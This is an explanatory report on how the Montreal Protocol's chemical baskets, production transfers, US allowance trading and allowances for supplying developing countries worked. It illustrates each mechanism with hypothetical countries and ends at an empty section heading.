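Limiting a whole group of chemicals rather than particular uses had support from industry before the negotiations began. At a workshop in Leesburg, R. C. Knollys of the Federation of European Aerosol Associations argued that an overall limit would be more effective in the long run than controlling a single source of emissions. His members had an interest in this view, since aerosols were the most likely target of a ban. But modelling presented at the same workshop gave it some support. UNEP reports that adding an aerosol ban to a cap on production capacity reduced the predicted ozone loss in 2100 only from 4 to 3 per cent.

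Earlier experience also supported his view. In 1974 more than half of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 used in the United States went into aerosols. As American demand for aerosols fell, production of the two chemicals by the companies that reported to an industry association dropped from 812,522 tonnes in 1974 to under 600,000 in 1982. By 1987, according to McDonald, it was back up to 806,476 tonnes because use had grown in other countries and other applications. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, add that producers made up for lost aerosol sales by promoting new uses, such as CFC-113 in aerospace and electronics. Neither a new use nor a switch to another CFC in the group gets around a limit on the whole basket, because neither raises the permitted total.

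Aerosols were again the first target after governments signed the treaty. Substitutes were cheap and well known, but countries differed greatly in how much they could reduce their CFC use this way. The figures below come from McDonald, who gives total CFC use for Japan and Canada but only CFC-11 and CFC-12 for the Community.

| | Total use (tonnes) | Aerosol share | Largest use |
|---|---|---|---|
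| European Community, 1986 | 259,250 | 53% | Aerosols |
| Japan, 1986 | 132,925 | 9% | Cleaning, 47% |
| Canada, published 1988 | 20,800 | 9% | Refrigeration, 36% |

The Community negotiated a voluntary agreement with aerosol producers to reduce their use of CFCs by 90 per cent by the end of 1990. Measured against 1986, that is a cut of about 122,600 tonnes, or 47 per cent of the Community's use of CFC-11 and CFC-12. It is also about 40 per cent of the five CFCs that the Community's producers sold within the Community, so the agreement could supply most of a 50 per cent cut that was not due until 1998. McDonald was writing in 1989 and could report only the agreement, not its results. In 1987, the last year in the Community's figures, CFC use in aerosols was still rising slightly and use in foam had grown by 13 per cent.

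Canada proposed to ban most aerosol uses from January 1990, but even a complete ban would have eliminated only 1,900 tonnes. A 20 per cent cut required about 4,200 tonnes, so Canada also needed reductions in foam or refrigeration. It proposed to ban the use of CFCs in making food and drink containers. Japan's CFC production kept rising until 1988, when it reached about 150,000 tonnes, according to the country's Ministry of the Environment.

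A country that cut aerosols first reduced emissions sooner than one that made an equal cut in refrigeration, because a spray can releases its CFCs almost immediately, while a refrigerator may hold them for years. The weights do not reflect this difference, so a tonne counts the same in either use.

### What a basket postpones

The same freedom lets a country put off its hardest cuts. Suppose Westvale's aerosols originally used 26,000 tonnes of CFCs and it makes the whole 20 per cent cut there. To reach 50 per cent, it must remove another 27,000 ODP tonnes, but only 8,000 remain in aerosols. The other 19,000 must come from refrigeration, foam and electronics in a single step.

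These industries have had extra years to find substitutes, which helps if they use the time. But while aerosol makers can still cut their CFC use cheaply, CFCs need not become very expensive, so a refrigerator maker has little immediate reason to change. The later scheduled cuts give it a reason to prepare, if it believes governments will keep to the schedule.

Quotas could change the harder uses too. *Policy and Entrepreneurial Responses to the Montreal Protocol*, an OECD technical paper, examines how electronics firms replaced CFC-113 and methyl chloroform in Hong Kong, Korea, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand. It concludes that quantitative restrictions were highly effective in reducing CFC consumption there.

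The freedom to choose also helped countries that still had many CFC aerosols to cut, which the 1986 baseline already favored. McDonald expected it to give the Community's manufacturers more time than American ones to find substitutes for the harder uses. According to a US State Department memorandum, the Interior Department complained during the negotiations that the Community and Japan had not followed the United States in banning CFC aerosols.

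A wrong weight can also lead a country to cut the wrong chemical. The last column of Westvale's table shows each cut recalculated with the ODPs from the 2014 scientific assessment, which are lower for CFC-12 and almost unchanged for CFC-113. The three choices count equally under the treaty, but by the 2014 values the solvent cut prevents 39 per cent more ozone loss than the refrigeration cut. Both still reduce the harm considerably. The error matters more when a country uses the basket to increase one chemical while cutting another.

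HCFCs provide an example. The treaty counts HCFC-141b, used mainly to make foam, at 0.11 and HCFC-22 at 0.055. A country that gives up two tonnes of HCFC-22 may therefore use one more tonne of HCFC-141b. On the 2014 estimates of 0.034 and 0.102, this exchange increases the harm by half:

0.102 ÷ (2 × 0.034) = 1.5

### HCFCs: removing the most harmful first

Some governments decided which HCFCs to phase out first instead of leaving the choice to the market. The US Environmental Protection Agency ended the production and import of HCFC-141b, apart from limited exemptions, at the start of 2003, a year before the treaty required industrial countries to cut their HCFCs by 35 per cent. In 2010 the agency stopped allowing new HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b for most purposes other than servicing existing equipment. The national total still had to meet the treaty's limit.

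In 2007 the Parties encouraged developing countries to follow a similar order. They asked the fund that pays these countries' costs to prioritize projects that phase out HCFCs with higher ODPs first, while taking national circumstances into account.

Removing HCFC-141b first lets a country use more HCFC-22 for refrigeration. Each tonne of HCFC-141b that foam makers give up allows two tonnes of HCFC-22, which a country with many air conditioners may need for repairs. But this exchange can be bad for the climate. The treaty's annexes list a global warming potential of 725 for HCFC-141b and 1,810 for HCFC-22. Replacing one tonne of HCFC-141b with two of HCFC-22 therefore keeps the ODP total the same but raises the potential warming fivefold, from 725 to 3,620 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

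### HFCs: weighting by warming

The Parties weight HFCs by global warming potential (GWP), the warming that a kilogram of a gas causes over 100 years relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Under paragraph 2 of the current Article 3, in UNEP's text, each Party uses the GWPs listed in the treaty's annexes. The rest of the calculation is the same as for CFCs.

Take a country that uses 1,000 tonnes each of HFC-134a, with a GWP of 1,430, and HFC-125, with a GWP of 3,500. Its total is

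1,000 × 1,430 + 1,000 × 3,500 = 4.93 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent

A 10 per cent cut equals 493,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The country can achieve this by cutting 345 tonnes of HFC-134a or only 141 tonnes of HFC-125.

The weights matter much more in the HFC basket than in the first CFC basket. The original CFCs have weights from 0.6 to 1, so replacing one with the same mass of another could cut a user's calculated level by at most 40 per cent. The weights of widely used HFCs range from 124 for HFC-152a to 4,470 for HFC-143a. Many air conditioners contain a blend of equal parts HFC-125 and HFC-32, with a GWP of about 2,088. A manufacturer that switches to the same mass of pure HFC-32, which has a GWP of 675, cuts its calculated level by 68 per cent.

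Countries will also keep this choice for longer with HFCs than they did with CFCs. Once the CFC limit reached zero, nothing remained to trade within the basket, but the final HFC limits are 15 or 20 per cent of the baseline. In Mongabay's *Ever-evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties* (2021), Megumi Seki of the Ozone Secretariat explained that some uses still had no alternative, such as HFC-134a in medical inhalers. A country can continue to supply inhalers as long as it cuts other HFC uses enough to stay within its limit.

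The use of 100-year GWPs affects which exchanges look harmless. Giving up a tonne of HFC-125 allows a country 5.2 tonnes of HFC-32, which has a much shorter lifetime. The IPCC's 2007 assessment lists 20-year GWPs of 6,350 for HFC-125 and 2,330 for HFC-32. Over 20 years, the 5.2 tonnes of HFC-32 would cause nearly twice as much warming as the tonne of HFC-125 they replaced.

An additional rule applies to HFC-23, which has a GWP of 14,800 and is mainly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22. Factories must destroy their HFC-23 emissions as far as practicable, and governments count what escapes from each plant through leaks, vents and destruction equipment. A country therefore cannot cut other HFCs to make up for HFC-23 that a factory vents needlessly.

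## How did production transfers between countries work, and who used them?

The treaty lets countries choose which chemicals in a basket to cut and where to make what remains. One Party can transfer some or all of its permitted production to another, which the treaty calls industrial rationalization. Under the treaty's definition, quoted in *Lessons from Existing Trading Systems for International Greenhouse Gas Emission Trading* (Mullins 1997), a review for the OECD, the purpose of a transfer is to save costs or to cover shortages expected when plants close.

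Transfers save money because many of a chemical plant's costs are the same whether it runs at full or half capacity. In the oral history published by ADST, Reinstein explains that firms do not run plants below about 70 per cent of capacity. As demand or a limit falls, they close plants one at a time and run the others at about 90 per cent.

Alvia and Borland are two invented countries. Each has one CFC plant that can make 20,000 ODP tonnes a year and made 18,000 in 1986. The treaty now limits each country to half of its 1986 production.

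| Production (ODP tonnes a year) | Alvia | Borland | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 baseline | 18,000 | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| Limit at 50% | 9,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Limit after Alvia transfers all its production | 0 | 18,000 | 18,000 |

Without a transfer, both plants run at 45 per cent of capacity. If Alvia closes its plant and transfers its 9,000-tonne production limit, Borland's plant runs at 90 per cent and the combined limit stays at 18,000 tonnes. Suppose a plant costs $10 million a year to keep open and each tonne costs another $500 to make. Making 18,000 tonnes then costs $29 million a year with two plants and $19 million with one, a saving of about $560 a tonne.

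The transfer leaves each country's consumption limit unchanged, so its users may have as much CFC as before. If both limits are 9,000 tonnes, Borland can keep 9,000 of the 18,000 tonnes it makes and must export the rest, and Alvia can import 9,000. This is possible only because the treaty limits production and consumption separately. Reinstein recalls that flexibility for industry was part of the compromise that produced the two limits.

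### The 1987 rules

The original treaty had two provisions for moving production. According to UNEP's version of the 1987 text, every country that made CFCs could exceed its production limit by 10 per cent of its 1986 production during the freeze and after the 20 per cent cut, and by 15 per cent after the 50 per cent cut. Production could therefore reach 110, then 90, then 65 per cent of the 1986 level. A country could use this extra production only for industrial rationalization or to supply developing countries.

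The margin would have let Borland make an extra 2,700 tonnes (15 per cent of 18,000), for a total of 11,700 tonnes, or only 59 per cent of its plant's capacity. Under paragraph 5 of Article 2, however, a country whose calculated CFC production in 1986 was below 25 kilotonnes (25,000 ODP tonnes) could transfer production to any other Party, or receive it from any other, regardless of the margin. The two countries' combined production had to stay within their combined limits.

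Only one of the two countries in a transfer had to be small. A country that made 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could take over all of Alvia's production, or send Alvia part of its own. Two countries that each made 100,000 tonnes could transfer production only within the margin, so after the 50 per cent cut one could take over at most 15,000 of the other's 50,000 tonnes. The negotiators may have been thinking of countries with a single plant, which cannot respond to a falling limit by closing one plant and running another at full capacity at home.

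Paragraph 5 covered only CFCs, while the margin also covered halons. Paragraph 5 explicitly required the countries to notify the treaty's secretariat by the time of the transfer and to stay within their combined limit. The text creating the margin stated neither requirement, so it was open to dispute whether a country could use the margin without another country cutting production.

### Did someone else have to cut?

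Government experts had the question on their agenda in Nairobi in March 1988, but UNEP records no conclusion. They disagreed about it in The Hague that October. According to UNEP, several delegations held that one country could increase production only if another reduced it by a corresponding amount. Others thought countries could rationalize their industries without "formal and burdensome production transfer mechanisms", as long as they did not increase exports to non-Parties before 1993. They argued that a stricter rule could discourage cheaper ways of complying. The group suggested that the Parties take legal advice.

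Under the looser reading, world production could have risen to 110 per cent of its 1986 level during the freeze if every producer had used the full margin. The extra 10 per cent was about 91,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs a year, based on the 1985 figures that the treaty's scientists had used. Consumption limits would have kept most of it out of industrial countries, but they did not restrict sales to non-Parties until 1993. The looser reading therefore depended on the promise about exports to non-Parties, which the treaty had no rule to enforce.

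The Parties chose the strict reading at their first meeting, in 1989. UNEP's *Decision I/12D* states that one country cannot increase its production "without a corresponding reduction of production in another country". UNEP's *Decision I/12G*, from the same meeting, states that no provision of the treaty allows a country to increase production for export to non-Parties. Countries could still use the margin separately to supply developing countries, without another country having to cut production.

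### The rule in force

The London changes of 1990 removed the size restrictions. UNEP's text of the current paragraph 5 allows any Party to transfer any part of its permitted production to any other Party for one or more control periods, and no longer requires a particular purpose. The two Parties' combined production must stay within their combined limits for each group of chemicals, and both must notify the secretariat of the terms and the period. UNEP's *Appendix II* lists these notices separately from the annual data reports because countries must send them whenever a transfer occurs.

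The rule covers every chemical family with a declining limit, including HFCs. It leaves out only hydrobromofluorocarbons and bromochloromethane, which never had any permitted production to transfer.

Because the test applies to a whole group, a transfer can also change which chemical is made. If Alvia gives up 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, with an ODP of 1, Borland can make 1,250 tonnes of CFC-113, with an ODP of 0.8.

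Governments can add their own conditions. The European Union's (2009) regulation on ozone-depleting substances also applies the term "industrial rationalization" to transfers between producers within one member state. The treaty does not regulate these transfers because they leave the national total unchanged.

### Who transferred production

The best figures come from the United States, where EPA recorded companies' trades. Mullins reports these trades by year in unweighted kilograms, converted here to tonnes.

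| Year | International trades | Tonnes | Trades between US companies | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | – | – | 4 | 1,152 |
| 1990 | – | – | 15 | 1,017 |
| 1991 | – | – | 48 | 80,707 |
| 1992 | 1 | 541 | 171 | 73,355 |
| 1993 | 4 | 11,695 | 123 | 67,264 |
| 1994 | 9 | 13,452 | 138 | 56,657 |
| 1995 | 6 | 10,329 | 62 | 40,933 |
| Total | 20 | 36,016 | 561 | 321,085 |

From 1992 to 1995, international trades made up 13 per cent of the tonnage traded. They were few but large, averaging about 1,800 tonnes, compared with about 480 for domestic trades. These figures combine purchases and sales, so they do not show whether production moved into or out of the United States. Mullins also mentions about 40 international trades totalling 45,000 tonnes between 1989 and 1995. These larger figures may include trades from before 1992, for which the yearly data are blank.

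European companies traded between 20,000 and 40,000 tonnes in 1992 and 1993, much of it between member states of the Community. Mullins warns that nobody knows how much was traded internationally in total, because companies treated the information as commercially sensitive until the phase-out date.

Mullins describes only one transfer in detail, and it closely fits Reinstein's reasoning. When demand for methyl chloroform declined, Dow Chemical stopped making it in Canada and moved 4,500 tonnes of production to the United States. Making more in the United States and shipping it to Canada was cheaper than running two plants below capacity. The arrangement was short-lived because Dow stopped its American production at the end of 1993.

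Transfers continued on a small scale after industrial countries had ended ordinary CFC production. UNEP's *Information provided by Parties in accordance with Article 7* (2009) shows that in 2008 Spain received rights to make 1,044.5 ODP tonnes of CFCs and the United States 412.0. The ordinary production limit had been zero since 1996, so the rights almost certainly came from other countries' allowances for supplying developing countries. UNEP does not name the countries that gave them up.

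Spain needed its transfer to comply. It made 1,081.5 ODP tonnes for developing countries, about 674 more than its own allowance of 407.7. The United States would have complied even without its transfer, since it made 453.8 ODP tonnes for developing countries and had its own allowance of 821.9.

There is no sign that any country has relied on a transfer recently. UNEP's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) covers the 33 industrial countries that had reported 2025 data by late August. Of these, only Japan and the Netherlands exceeded a production limit, both by a few tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. Japan's excess was for laboratory use, and the Netherlands' was an unintended by-product awaiting destruction.

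### Sharing a consumption limit

Ordinary transfers move production. Two other provisions let some countries share or transfer consumption.

The European Community's members may meet their consumption limits jointly under paragraph 8 of Article 2. For example, if two members have limits of 25,000 and 5,000 ODP tonnes, one may consume 28,000 and the other 2,000, because the total is still 30,000. They must tell the secretariat the terms of their agreement before the reduction it covers takes effect, but they do not need to give notice of each CFC shipment between them. The agreement operates only if every member state and the Community are Parties and have notified the secretariat of how they will carry it out.

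As a result, the data reported under the treaty largely omit individual members' consumption. According to UNEP's *Information provided by the Parties in accordance with Article 7* (2005), members that met the procedural requirements could report only their production, while the Community reported consumption for all of them. The Community reported CFC consumption of 196 ODP tonnes for 2004, against a baseline of 301,930, and essential-use exemptions covered all of it. The secretariat assumed that 17 members that had never produced controlled substances, or had stopped, were still producing none unless they reported otherwise.

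Joint fulfilment never covered CFC production. If a British company wanted to take over a French company's output, the two countries needed a production transfer, even though they already shared a consumption limit. This probably explains why so much of the European trade that Mullins reports was between member states. The current treaty also allows members to share production limits, but only for HFCs.

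Paragraph 5 bis of Article 2 lets one industrial country transfer HCFC consumption to another. The country giving it up must have consumed no more than 0.25 ODP-weighted kilograms of the original CFCs per person in 1989. For a country of 10 million people, that is 2,500 ODP tonnes. If such a country has an HCFC baseline of 100 ODP tonnes, a limit of 65 and actual consumption of 40, it can transfer the unused 25 tonnes, enough for the recipient to use about 450 tonnes of HCFC-22.

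The condition on CFC use barred the heaviest users from selling. The United States, for example, consumed roughly 1.4 kilograms of controlled substances per head in 1986, several times the threshold. The text gives no reason for the condition, but the negotiators may have wanted to stop heavy users from profiting from the CFC additions to their HCFC baselines, which were the largest.

UNEP's reporting form still includes a reminder for both countries to notify the secretariat of an HCFC transfer, but the compliance data contain no evidence that any country needed a transfer. Among the industrial countries that had reported when UNEP compiled its data for 2004 and 2008, none had exceeded its HCFC consumption limit.

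### American company allowances

In 1988 the United States divided its national limits among companies according to their 1986 production and imports, because a national limit does not set how much each factory can make. By Mullins's count, allowances went to five CFC producers, three halon producers, 14 CFC importers and six halon importers.

EPA issued separate allowances for production and consumption, to match the treaty's two limits. Making a kilogram used up one of each, while importing a kilogram used up only a consumption allowance. A company that exported a kilogram to another Party could get a consumption allowance back once it proved the export. In EPA's example, a producer with allowances for 20 kilograms of production and 15 of consumption can make only 15 kilograms at first. If it exports five, it receives five more consumption allowances and can make the remaining five.

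Companies had to hold allowances before they made or imported ozone-depleting chemicals, and could not carry unused allowances into the next control period. Before trading allowances, companies had to notify the EPA, which checked the seller's balance and had three working days to object. Because the allowances were valuable, the government also taxed these chemicals to recover some of the companies' gain.

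The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 required each trade to reduce production below what it would otherwise have been. EPA could not know what a company would have done without a trade, so it assumed that the company would have used every allowance. Its 1992 rule deducted an extra 1 per cent of the amount transferred from the seller's remaining allowances. If a company with 200 allowances transferred 100, it kept 99, and the two companies together could make 199 kilograms instead of 200.

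EPA had also considered offsets of 0.1 and 2 per cent. Companies objected that a larger offset would discourage trading. One company that bought carbon tetrachloride as feedstock complained that it would lose 17 per cent of its allowances after 20 trades, because it had to return allowances to its supplier each time. EPA exempted trades that only returned allowances to a supplier.

The 1 per cent offset had little effect on total production. Even if it had applied to all 238,000 tonnes that American companies traded among themselves from 1992 to 1995, it would have removed about 2,400 tonnes over four years. That is less than 1 per cent of the annual American production baseline for CFCs, which was 311,021 ODP tonnes.

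### Could countries sell rights they did not need?

A transfer leaves the combined limit unchanged but can raise actual production. Suppose demand in Alvia has fallen and its plant makes only 6,000 of its permitted 9,000 ODP tonnes. Unused rights expire at the end of the control period, so if Alvia does nothing, the other 3,000 tonnes are never produced. If Alvia transfers those rights to Borland, Borland can make 12,000 tonnes instead of 9,000. Total production can then rise from 15,000 to 18,000 tonnes without either country breaking the treaty.

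According to EPA, Congress wanted to stop companies from transferring permitted production that would otherwise have gone unused. Section 616 of the amended Clean Air Act therefore lowered the US limit for a chemical when a company transferred production of it abroad. The new limit was the lowest of three figures, each minus the amount transferred: the treaty limit, the domestic limit and average actual production over the previous three years.

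Suppose that Alvia had the same rule, a domestic limit equal to its treaty limit of 9,000, and average production of 6,000. A transfer of 3,000 would leave it with the lower of these two figures:

- 9,000 − 3,000 = 6,000 ODP tonnes
- 6,000 − 3,000 = 3,000 ODP tonnes

Alvia's new limit is 3,000 tonnes. It has given up 6,000 tonnes of permitted production to transfer 3,000, and the two countries' combined production stays at 15,000.

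Companies disliked the rule because a single seller could lose allowances for the whole country's unused production. Some argued that it would discourage early cuts, since low production in recent years would increase the allowances lost in a later transfer. One company warned that it might be the only firm with enough allowances to make a transfer. EPA replied that the law caused the problem, but it agreed to spread the loss among companies if several transferred production of the same chemical.

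The companies' argument about early cuts had merit, but Congress was addressing a real problem. EPA acknowledged that American production of some controlled substances was already well below the permitted level, which left unused rights to sell. The treaty has no equivalent of section 616, so a country without such a law could transfer its unused rights freely.

Consumption limits provided a partial check, because Borland could sell its extra 3,000 tonnes only to users in countries with room under their own limits, or to developing countries whose limits had not yet begun. The amounts traded were also modest, with recorded American international trades averaging about 9,000 tonnes a year from 1992 to 1995. Even if all of this had been CFCs with an ODP of 1, and every trade had used rights that would otherwise have expired, the annual average would have equalled about 3 per cent of the American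 CFC production baseline. There are no comparable annual figures for trades between other countries.

### Notice without approval

The treaty requires countries to report a transfer but not to get permission for it. This keeps transfers quick and cheap, but it also means the secretariat cannot stop a faulty one. If Borland raises its limit by 9,000 tonnes and Alvia fails to lower its own, the two can make 27,000 tonnes instead of 18,000. Countries have nine months after the end of each year to report their production, so the secretariat might not discover the mistake until long after the factories have made the chemicals.

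By January 1994 the secretariat had received no notices of transfers, according to Mullins, although the American figures alone include five international trades by the end of 1993. The secretariat was not very concerned, because countries had stayed within their national limits. But a country that receives production may lawfully exceed its original limit, so nobody can judge its compliance without a record of the transfer. For example, Spain's 2008 figures would have looked like a breach without such a record.

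National governments did most of the checking. The European Commission and the member states involved had to approve a transfer in advance. They usually did, though sometimes after a delay, but the Commission refused one or two transfers of future years' rights that were not yet clearly defined. EPA would not let an American company use production rights from abroad until the other country's embassy confirmed in writing that its government had lowered the country's production limit.

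A transfer from a country with no limit was riskier still, because it could create new production rights without taking any away. EPA therefore required such a country to first set a binding limit equal to its average production over three years minus the amount transferred. Mullins reports that governments tended to reject transfers involving developing countries that did not yet have agreed limits.

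### Was this emissions trading?

In emissions trading, a government sets a total limit on pollution and lets polluters buy and sell shares of it. Production transfers look similar because they move permitted amounts between holders without changing the total. Mullins included them in a review of trading systems that might offer lessons for greenhouse gases, but found them more limited than fully developed systems such as American trading in sulphur dioxide allowances.

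Reinstein disagrees with people who call the transfers an early example of emission trading. He says they were "only capacity rationalization". He is right about the 1987 international rule, which limited who could transfer production and for what purpose. A country that received production could make more CFCs but not use or emit more, whereas a power company that buys sulphur dioxide allowances may emit more itself.

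The market was also small, with only 17 producers worldwide when the treaty took effect. Large companies negotiated transfers directly with one another, which kept the costs of each deal low but left firms with no public price for valuing their rights.

The description fits the later systems less well. The treaty no longer requires transfers to serve industrial rationalization, and American companies traded consumption allowances as well as production allowances, in hundreds of deals. Singapore went further by auctioning half of its national allowance and distributing the other half to registered users and distributors, who could then trade their permits. These permits worked much like emissions permits, except that they covered the supply of chemicals rather than their release.

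## Why could industrial countries go on producing for developing countries?

Industrial countries had to end ordinary CFC production at the start of 1996, but developing countries could keep using CFCs until the end of 2009. Most developing countries made no CFCs. UNEP's *April 1999 Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (1999) puts developing countries' combined CFC consumption in 1995 at 159,000 ODP tonnes and their production at 100,000. The remaining 59,000 tonnes had to come from industrial countries or from stocks.

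Without exports from industrial countries, developing countries would have gone short or built their own plants. According to EPA, the Parties thought it unwise for developing countries to spend scarce resources on new factories for chemicals that everyone intended to give up. The treaty therefore gives industrial countries a basic domestic needs allowance, which lets them exceed their production limits to supply Article 5 Parties.

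The allowance for supplying developing countries began at 10 per cent of the producer's 1986 output. The revised schedule kept it there until ordinary production ended, then raised it to 15 per cent. For a hypothetical country that made 100,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs in 1986, the allowance would be 10,000 tonnes a year at first and 15,000 after ordinary production ended.

| Stage | Ordinary limit (ODP tonnes) | Allowance | Maximum production |
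|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| 25% limit, 1994–95 | 25,000 | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| Zero limit, from 1996 | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

From 1996 Sudland's consumption limit is also zero, so apart from exempted uses it must export everything it makes under the allowance.

### What was a basic domestic need?

The 1987 treaty did not define "basic domestic needs". When government experts discussed the term in The Hague in October 1988, most thought it should not let a developing country make more CFC-containing goods for export. According to UNEP, some delegates read it more broadly, to include developing countries' exports and imports.

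The Parties chose the narrower reading of "basic domestic needs" at their first meeting, in 1989. Under UNEP's *Decision I/12C*, the term does not allow production of goods containing controlled substances "to expand for the purpose of supplying other countries". A developing country could import CFC-12 to repair its refrigerators and fill new ones for its own people, but not to expand production of refrigerators for export. The decision restricts only expansion, so existing exports could apparently continue.

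The likely aim was to stop manufacturers from moving to developing countries to escape the limits at home. But the rule was hard to enforce, because a chemical company knows who bought its CFC-12 but not where the finished refrigerators go. In 1994 the Parties asked a working group whether the definition needed clarifying. They also offered a simple form of paperwork, set out in UNEP's *Decision VI/14A*. Within 60 days of an import, the buyer's government could send the supplier's government a letter giving the quantity and stating that it was for basic domestic needs.

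A year later the Parties confirmed that developing countries could supply one another, within their own production limits once those limits took effect. UNEP's *Decision VII/9* refers to these countries' need for supplies at fair prices and to the danger of a supply monopoly. It also calls for all Parties to license imports and exports to prevent "oversupply and dumping".

### An allowance that took no account of demand

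Oversupply was possible because the allowance depended on how much a country had produced in 1986, when it was mostly supplying its own users and other industrial countries. That 1986 production had little to do with what developing countries needed ten years later.

From 1996 the allowance was about 46,700 ODP tonnes a year for the United States and roughly 66,000 for the European Community's members. Developing countries' consumption exceeded their production by only 25,600 ODP tonnes in 1997, less than a quarter of what the United States and the Community together could lawfully have supplied.

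Actual production was much lower than the allowance. Industrial countries other than Russia made 32,500 ODP tonnes of CFCs in 1997, some of it probably for essential uses such as medical inhalers. But the allowance let producers expand whenever they found buyers, and it would stay the same size while developing countries' own limits fell.

The 15 per cent allowance, which applied from 1996 onwards, also had no end date in the text given in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). In the United States, however, the Clean Air Act ended the exception for CFCs by 2010, according to EPA.

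### The Beijing correction

In June 1999 the European Community proposed to freeze this production and phase it out in line with the schedules for producers in developing countries. It argued that unrestricted supplies of CFCs could undermine those countries' efforts to stop using them, according to UNEP's *Report Of The Nineteenth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1999).

The Parties agreed in Beijing that December. UNEP's *Annex II* replaces the allowance of 15 per cent of 1986 output with each producer's average output for basic domestic needs in 1995–97, and reduces that figure in steps. Because this was an adjustment, it bound every Party without ratification. The baseline years had already passed, so no producer could raise its allowance by exporting more.

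Suppose that Sudland's output for developing countries averaged 6,000 ODP tonnes in 1995–97.

| Period | Rule | Sudland's ceiling (ODP tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| From 1996 | 15% of 1986 output | 15,000 |
| After the Beijing change | 100% of 1995–97 average | 6,000 |
| 2003–04 | 80% | 4,800 |
| 2005–06 | 50% | 3,000 |
| 2007–09 | 15% | 900 |
| From 2010 | 0% | 0 |

From 2001 to 2009 Sudland may make 30,300 ODP tonnes in total, compared with 135,000 under the old rule. The first step removes only production rights that Sudland was not using. If it continues to supply 6,000 ODP tonnes a year, it does not have to cut production until 2003.

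The Community's proposal had no 80 per cent step for CFCs. A June draft in UNEP's *The Report of the Legal Drafting Group on Possible Adjustments and Amendment* (1999) keeps the ceiling at the full average until 2005. One delegate said that month that governments were discussing a larger reduction, which may explain the 2003 step.

The new baseline needed a rule for production rights that one country had transferred to another. Under paragraph 9 of Article 2A, as UNEP gives it, these count for the country that gave them up. Suppose that in each of the three years Alvia made 4,000 ODP tonnes for developing countries and transferred the right to make another 2,000 to Borland, which made 8,000 in all:

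- Alvia's baseline is 4,000 + 2,000 = 6,000 ODP tonnes.
- Borland's baseline is 8,000 − 2,000 = 6,000 ODP tonnes.

If the Parties had counted only what each country's factories made, the baselines would have been 4,000 and 8,000. The transfer would then have shifted rights for the next decade, which would have been odd because a transfer lasts for a stated number of control periods. Alvia and Borland had also agreed on the transfer before anyone knew that 1995–97 would be the baseline for this allowance.

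### Would developing countries run short?

One delegate at the June meeting opposed the Community's approach. He wanted industrial countries to stop making CFCs and developing countries to supply themselves. The expert panel that advises the Parties on technology had just published forecasts that partly supported him. The table shows them in thousands of ODP tonnes. The last column is a rough estimate of the Beijing ceiling for all industrial countries together. It assumes that their exports exactly filled the gap between developing countries' consumption and production in 1995–97. That gap averaged 40,500 ODP tonnes.

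| Year | Developing countries' consumption | Their production | Shortfall | Approximate Beijing ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 68.8 | 79.8 | none | 40.5 |
| 2003 | 62.0 | 64.3 | none | 32.4 |
| 2005 | 58.6 | 43.8 | 14.8 | 20.3 |
| 2006 | 41.4 | 29.8 | 11.6 | 20.3 |
| 2007 | 20.6 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 2009 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 6.1 |

The panel expected developing countries to make more than they needed until 2003 and then to run short, mainly in 2005 and 2006. In its written report, it suggested that they could cover almost all of the shortage themselves, because the treaty let their producers exceed their limits by 10 per cent of a base level to meet basic domestic needs. UNEP gives this margin as 13,800 ODP tonnes.

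That figure seems too high. It is 10 per cent of these countries' average consumption in 1995–97, but the treaty bases their production limits on past production. Ten per cent of their average production is only 9,700, which would have left them about 5,000 short in 2005. The panel's co-chair was more cautious when presenting the findings in June, saying that shortages could follow after 2004 if industrial countries made no CFCs. A delegate pointed out the contradiction, and the co-chair attributed it to different assumptions.

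The Beijing schedule avoided this risk by keeping some industrial production until 2010. It removed most of the excess production rights, but on these rough figures its ceiling was still well above the expected shortfall in every year. In 2001, industrial countries could have added 40,500 ODP tonnes to a market that already had a surplus of 11,000.

### The American rule of 2005

EPA had allowed each American producer to make 10 per cent, and later 15 per cent, of its 1986 baseline for developing countries. It did not replace this rule until 29 December 2005, more than five years after the Beijing changes took effect. The delay probably did little harm, because American companies were exporting far less than either rule allowed.

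When EPA did act, it went further than the treaty by basing the CFC allowances on average exports in 2000–03 instead of 1995–97. It reasoned that the recent figures better reflected what developing countries needed. It also noted that CFC prices had been stable and that the United States had never been a major supplier to these countries. EPA lists the resulting baselines by company, and this report combines them for each chemical.

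| Chemical | Companies | Baseline (kg a year) | ODP tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Honeywell, Sigma Aldrich | 7,151 | 7.2 |
| CFC-113 | Honeywell, Sigma Aldrich, Fisher Scientific | 313,739 | 251.0 |
| CFC-114 | Honeywell, Sigma Aldrich | 24,799 | 24.8 |
| Total | | 345,689 | 282.9 |

Honeywell held nearly all of these rights. Fisher Scientific's entire baseline was five kilograms of CFC-113. Each company could make 50 per cent of its baseline in 2006, 15 per cent a year from 2007 to 2009, and nothing after that. Honeywell's allowance for CFC-113 was therefore about 157 tonnes in 2006 and 47 tonnes in 2007. Nobody could sell these chemicals in the United States, and every kilogram over the limit was a separate violation.

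The stricter baseline probably explains why the United States acquired rights to 412.0 ODP tonnes from abroad in 2008, although the treaty already allowed it more than it made. Under EPA's rule, American companies' own allowances that year were 15 per cent of 282.9, or 42.4 ODP tonnes. Adding the 412.0 gives 454.4, almost exactly the 453.8 that they made.

EPA was more generous with methyl bromide, because American companies supplied a large share of what developing countries used and the agency was less sure that other supplies were adequate. It kept the treaty's 1995–98 baseline, which came to 5,155 tonnes a year for three companies combined. They could make up to 80 per cent of that amount each year until the end of 2014.

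### Did cheap exports slow the switch?

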